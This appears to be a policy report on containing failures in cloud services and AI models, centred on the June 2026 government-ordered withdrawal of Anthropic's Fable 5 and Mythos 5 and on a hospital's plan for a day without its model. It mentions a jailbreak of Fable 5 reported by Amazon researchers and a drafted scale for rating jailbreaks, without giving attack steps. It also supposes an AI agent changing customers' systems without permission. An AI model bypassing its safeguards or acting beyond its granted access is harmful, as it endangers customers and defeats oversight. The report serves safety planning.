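Once engineers know about a problem, they can lose hours choosing a remedy. When GPT-5.2 failed on Azure in March, they worked on a correction for three hours before deciding to restore the earlier settings. A rule agreed in advance could shorten the delay. For example, it could require engineers to restore the earlier version if nobody has a fix within 30 minutes. They would still need the right to overrule it, since the earlier version may contain the fault.

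AI companies have no agreed rule for how serious a flaw must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easily others could find it. These ratings would be a better basis for a decision than an argument during the incident. But the companies drafting the scale sell AI models and would lose money from a withdrawal, so someone independent should probably check the ratings.

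### Stopping changes

A freeze on changes can help before anyone knows the cause. In February, Microsoft could have paused all its automated jobs at 19:46, when failures in several regions appeared related. This would have stopped the faulty job an hour and a half earlier, although the job may already have done much of its damage by then. If AI agents help run the cloud, the freeze has to cover them too.

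A freeze also delays other changes. Some Azure Front Door customers had to wait a week to change their settings after the October 2025 outage, and a long freeze can hold up security fixes. Repairing the outage requires an exemption from the freeze, which is a weak point because engineers had caused an earlier Front Door failure that month by bypassing the checks during a clean-up.

Delays before a change spreads are most useful when an alarm can stop the change automatically. If Microsoft had made the February job wait 30 minutes before each new region, the job would have reached seven regions by 21:18, when engineers switched it off. If the alert at 18:29 had also stopped it automatically, it would have reached only one, provided that trouble in one region was enough to set off the alert. Microsoft planned to connect the job to its measures of service health by May 2026. Delays and automatic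 stops would also suit data that a provider copies worldwide, like Google's policy with blank fields.

A cap on how much one command can change limits the damage from a mistake even if no alarm goes off. But an emergency stop may have to change everything at once, and a tool that can never remove more than 5% of a service's capacity could not withdraw a dangerous model. Providers therefore need a separate emergency control that can only shut systems down, requires two people's approval and is easy to reverse.

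Recovery commands also have to reach the affected systems. According to AWS, during the Virginia outage in October 2025 its engineers took almost an hour and a half to restore key internal tools, which then helped them with the rest of the recovery. In Azure's West US region the following July, recovery commands depended on the connection that the fault had cut. Operators need a network path, logins and contact lists that do not depend on the affected cloud. A separate path also gives intruders another way in, so it needs strict protection, and AI agents' credentials should not work on it.

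### When isolation does harm

The February job was a form of isolation, since it closed access to protect data. It did harm because it closed accounts that new servers were using. Before closing an account, the job could have checked for anonymous reads in the past day. Accounts that supply new servers all over the world would have failed that check. Some old accounts that ought to be closed would fail it too, so a person would have to review the accounts that failed.

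A similar preview would help before isolating an AI service. Google's agent, for instance, repairs minor faults by itself. If Google paused every AI agent as a precaution during a large failure, engineers would have to take over those repairs when they were busiest. They could do so if there were enough of them and they had kept in practice.

Isolation can also shut out people needed for the repair. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them. It is not known whether the ban slowed the company's work on a fix.

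### Keeping essential services running

During a failure, engineers can often save capacity for the most urgent work. In Virginia, AWS postponed background jobs so that its Lambda service could answer requests that someone was waiting for. But a provider usually can't tell whether a request comes from an emergency department or a games company. In London, Google gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity, which is fair to those who paid but may leave out a hospital that hadn't reserved any.

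Hospitals and other essential users could register in advance for priority. The register would need an outside check, because every customer has a reason to call its own work essential. An attacker could use the register to choose targets, so the provider should not publish it.

Customers can protect themselves more easily if they have a substitute ready. On 16 July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model had errors for four and a half hours in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, and about 31% of requests failed at the peak. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) notes that users could avoid the errors by choosing another model.

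### Restarting from nothing

Restoring a service is hardest when everything has stopped, because its parts may need each other to start. After the power failure in Azure's West US region on 7 February 2026, networks had to come back first, then storage, then the servers that keep their data there. The last servers came back about 12 hours after generators had restored power to the whole site.

Four of the six groups of storage machines restarted normally, but many machines in the other two failed to start, and no automatic process could recover them. Meanwhile, so many servers needed repair at once that they overloaded the systems coordinating the repairs. Engineers sped up the work by postponing the less important repairs.

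A rehearsal could reveal these problems. It would have to start with every machine off, since restarting one machine while its neighbours are running does not show whether the whole group can start. A provider can't switch off a region full of customers for practice, but it could rehearse in a new region before customers arrive, or in a smaller copy. The smaller copy might not reproduce overloads that occur only at full size.

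The rehearsal should include restoring stored settings, because a last known good configuration can contain the fault. It should also cover the return to normal. In Virginia, AWS began easing its limits on requests at 11:23 Pacific time and removed the last one at 13:50. It turned automatic failover back on only at 14:09, after servers were starting normally. That order is sensible because failover had earlier removed healthy machines.

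### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused the withdrawal of two AI models that customers were already using. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards, especially against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend software.

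At 17:21 Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) cites sources who said the company had 90 minutes to take the models down, after Amazon raised concerns with officials about a jailbreak.

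An order aimed at some users led Anthropic to cut off everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A more selective cutoff might have spared American users, but it would have required Anthropic to collect and check proof of nationality.

The withdrawal also had to reach companies that resell the models. That Friday, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day.

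Security teams probably lost the most. A former White House cyber official said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies with access to Mythos were using it to find software flaws and test their defences. By Sunday more than a hundred technology and security executives had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. Most other customers lost less. *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), from the research firm Gartner, calls the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

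The quickest replacement was an older Claude model. Anthropic's other models were still available, so Copilot users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same day. There is no good public data on how many customers switched or how long they took to adapt their software. Where customers had chosen Fable 5 for work that weaker models could not do, Gartner expected that work to "fail back" to people.

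Some customers considered models from other companies, including Chinese ones that anyone can download. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that in the week of the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, were all Chinese. The order is unlikely to be the main reason for their lead, because Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there and are much cheaper. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while Fable 5 cost $50.

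If shutdowns push customers towards downloadable models, later shutdowns will be less effective, since neither a developer nor a government can recall a copy that runs on a customer's own machines. A hospital might reasonably value that protection from shutdowns, but a dangerous flaw in its copy would also remain until the hospital acted.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited a little longer.

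The restored service had a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints about restricted coding and censored answers to basic biology questions. Customers therefore had a reason to repeat their tests before moving important work back.

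### Why dependence raises the bar for a shutdown

The more organisations depend on a model, the more certain an official may want to be before ordering its withdrawal. Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would cause harm H, which a shutdown would prevent. The shutdown lasts d days and costs each of N customers an amount c per day. It does more good than harm, on average, if

pH > Ncd.

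Suppose the possible harm is $1 billion, each customer loses $500 a day and the shutdown lasts 19 days.

| Customers | Loss per customer per day | Length | Total cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 | 19 days | $95 million | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | $500 | 19 days | $950 million | 95% |
| 100,000 | $50 | 19 days | $95 million | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | $500 | 1 day | $50 million | 5% |

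With ten times as many customers, the official has to be almost certain. A good substitute that cuts each customer's loss to $50 a day brings the threshold back down, and so does a shorter shutdown. (All these figures are invented, and the formula ignores the fact that some losses, such as a missed diagnosis, are hard to express in money.)

The threshold rises only if the harm stays the same as the number of customers grows. This is roughly the case if a model helps one criminal attack a power company. But if a model gives its own users dangerous medical advice, more users mean more harm, and the threshold may not rise. Dependence is therefore a greater obstacle to a shutdown when the shutdown would protect outsiders but harm customers.

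Dependence can also create political pressure to end a restriction. Earlier in 2026, the US government tried to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Agencies still began testing the company's Mythos model once it appeared, and Axios' *AI+ Government* concludes that the government "couldn't ice Anthropic out for long".

The June order came when Fable 5 was three days old, so it is weak evidence that a government could withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year. Officials might hesitate much longer in that case, even with better evidence of danger.

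### Who could order isolation

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own use of a model and its own agents | Anyone else's use |
| Cloud provider | Its own systems and the models it hosts | Copies on other clouds |
| AI company | Its models on its own services, and on others' clouds with their help | Copies that customers have downloaded |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it order a company to stop | Systems beyond its legal reach |

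A customer can act fastest because it needs nobody's permission to stop using a model. The cloud provider and the AI company can protect many more people, but they lose revenue when they act and may owe customers an explanation. The government has no direct commercial interest, but in June it relied on companies for both the warning and the shutdown.

These parties should agree in advance on who acts if they disagree. Suppose a cloud provider suspects that an agent built on another company's model is changing customers' systems without permission, and the AI company thinks the evidence is weak. The provider could at least suspend the agent's permissions on its own cloud while they investigate. Withdrawing the model from every customer could wait for stronger evidence.

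### Laws and proposals

The US government has not published the June Anthropic order. Its legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department regularly uses this law to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence for certain exports. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

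The Kill Switch Act, a US bill, is designed for AI emergencies. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order corrective action after determining that an incident covered by the bill had occurred. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that used an emergency capability covered by the bill would have to report that use to the secretary within 15 days.

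Two days before the order, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The proposal covers four risks, including loss of control over AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. As reported, the proposal mainly concerns model releases, which leave more time for testing than an emergency does.

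Cloud providers' clearest duties in this area come from the British and EU financial rules described earlier. British regulators can order a designated provider to take or stop an action, but these powers exist to protect the financial system, so they are poorly suited to withdrawing a model that hospitals and schools also use.

One objection to emergency powers is that officials may be wrong. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model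 on the market".

A government could also use the power against a company it dislikes. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment, since President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked that label and wrote that the law did not allow the government to brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the order was not published.

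Fear of such orders may also make companies less open. A legal expert quoted by Bloomberg Government asked why an AI company would cooperate voluntarily with government testing if the results could lead to a sudden ban. This is a serious problem for containment, which depends on people reporting flaws early.

A court hearing before every shutdown would protect companies from mistakes and abuse, but it could take days, and the faulty policy at Google reached every region within seconds. A sensible compromise would let officials order a short stop, perhaps for 72 hours, if they gave the company their evidence at once. A judge would have to approve any extension. A short stop harms customers less than a long one, so officials could justify it on weaker evidence. Officials might still renew it too readily, and three days without an essential service can do serious harm, so customers would also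 need to prepare for a stop themselves.

### A hospital without its model for 24 hours

Suppose a hospital uses one hosted model through one cloud. The model sorts patients' messages by urgency, drafts discharge letters, writes up clinic visits and summarises research for staff. One morning the model goes down, and it stays down until the next day.

The hospital should already have a list of everything that uses the model, including other companies' products with it built in. Gartner recommends ranking these uses by how critical they are, how much they do without human involvement, how easily people can reverse their actions, and how much they depend on one model. The hospital can then decide which tasks people must take over and which can wait.

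| Task | Daily volume | Plan for the cut-off | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages | 1,200 | Nurses read each one, at two minutes a message | 40 hours |
| Discharge letters | 80 | Doctors write the 20 for patients whose medicines have changed; 60 wait | 5 hours |
| Clinic notes | 300 | Doctors type short notes | 15 hours |
| Research summaries | Varies | Stop | None |

On these invented figures, the hospital needs 60 extra hours of work, or 7.5 eight-hour shifts. Nurses do most of it, because urgent messages can't wait until the next day. The hospital therefore needs a rota of nurses it can call in, and a way to reach them without the failed cloud.

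If the whole cloud fails, hospital staff may also be unable to open patient records. They need recent copies of medication lists, allergies and appointments on a system inside the hospital, with printed copies for the busiest wards. They also need a login that does not depend on the cloud, and printed instructions for the first hour.

A second model could take over some of the work. It could run on the same cloud if only the first model had been withdrawn, as in June, but would have to run on a different one if the cloud itself had failed. Either way, the hospital needs a signed contract, permission to send patients' data to the second model, enough reserved capacity and recent tests with its own messages. If the second model misses urgent messages that the first would have caught, nurses should sort the messages instead.

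If the cut-off lasts a single day, relying on nurses may be better than keeping a second model, which costs money and needs regular testing. If it lasts 19 days, sorting messages by hand would take 760 nurse-hours, and 1,140 discharge letters would be waiting at the end. Few hospitals could manage that, so a second model is probably worth having for those two tasks.

The hospital may also have to disconnect itself from the model. If the model starts marking urgent messages as routine, it will still appear to be working, and the hospital can't safely wait for the provider to agree that something is wrong. A named person on every shift should have the authority to disconnect it. The hospital should also keep its own record of each message, the priority the model assigned and the model version. Nurses could then review the previous days' messages and call any patient whose treatment was wrongly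 delayed.

Twice a year, the hospital should switch the model off for a few hours on an ordinary weekday, with extra staff present. The drill would test whether two minutes a message is realistic and whether the printed phone numbers are still correct. It should end with staff reconnecting the model to a small share of the messages and checking its decisions before giving it the rest.
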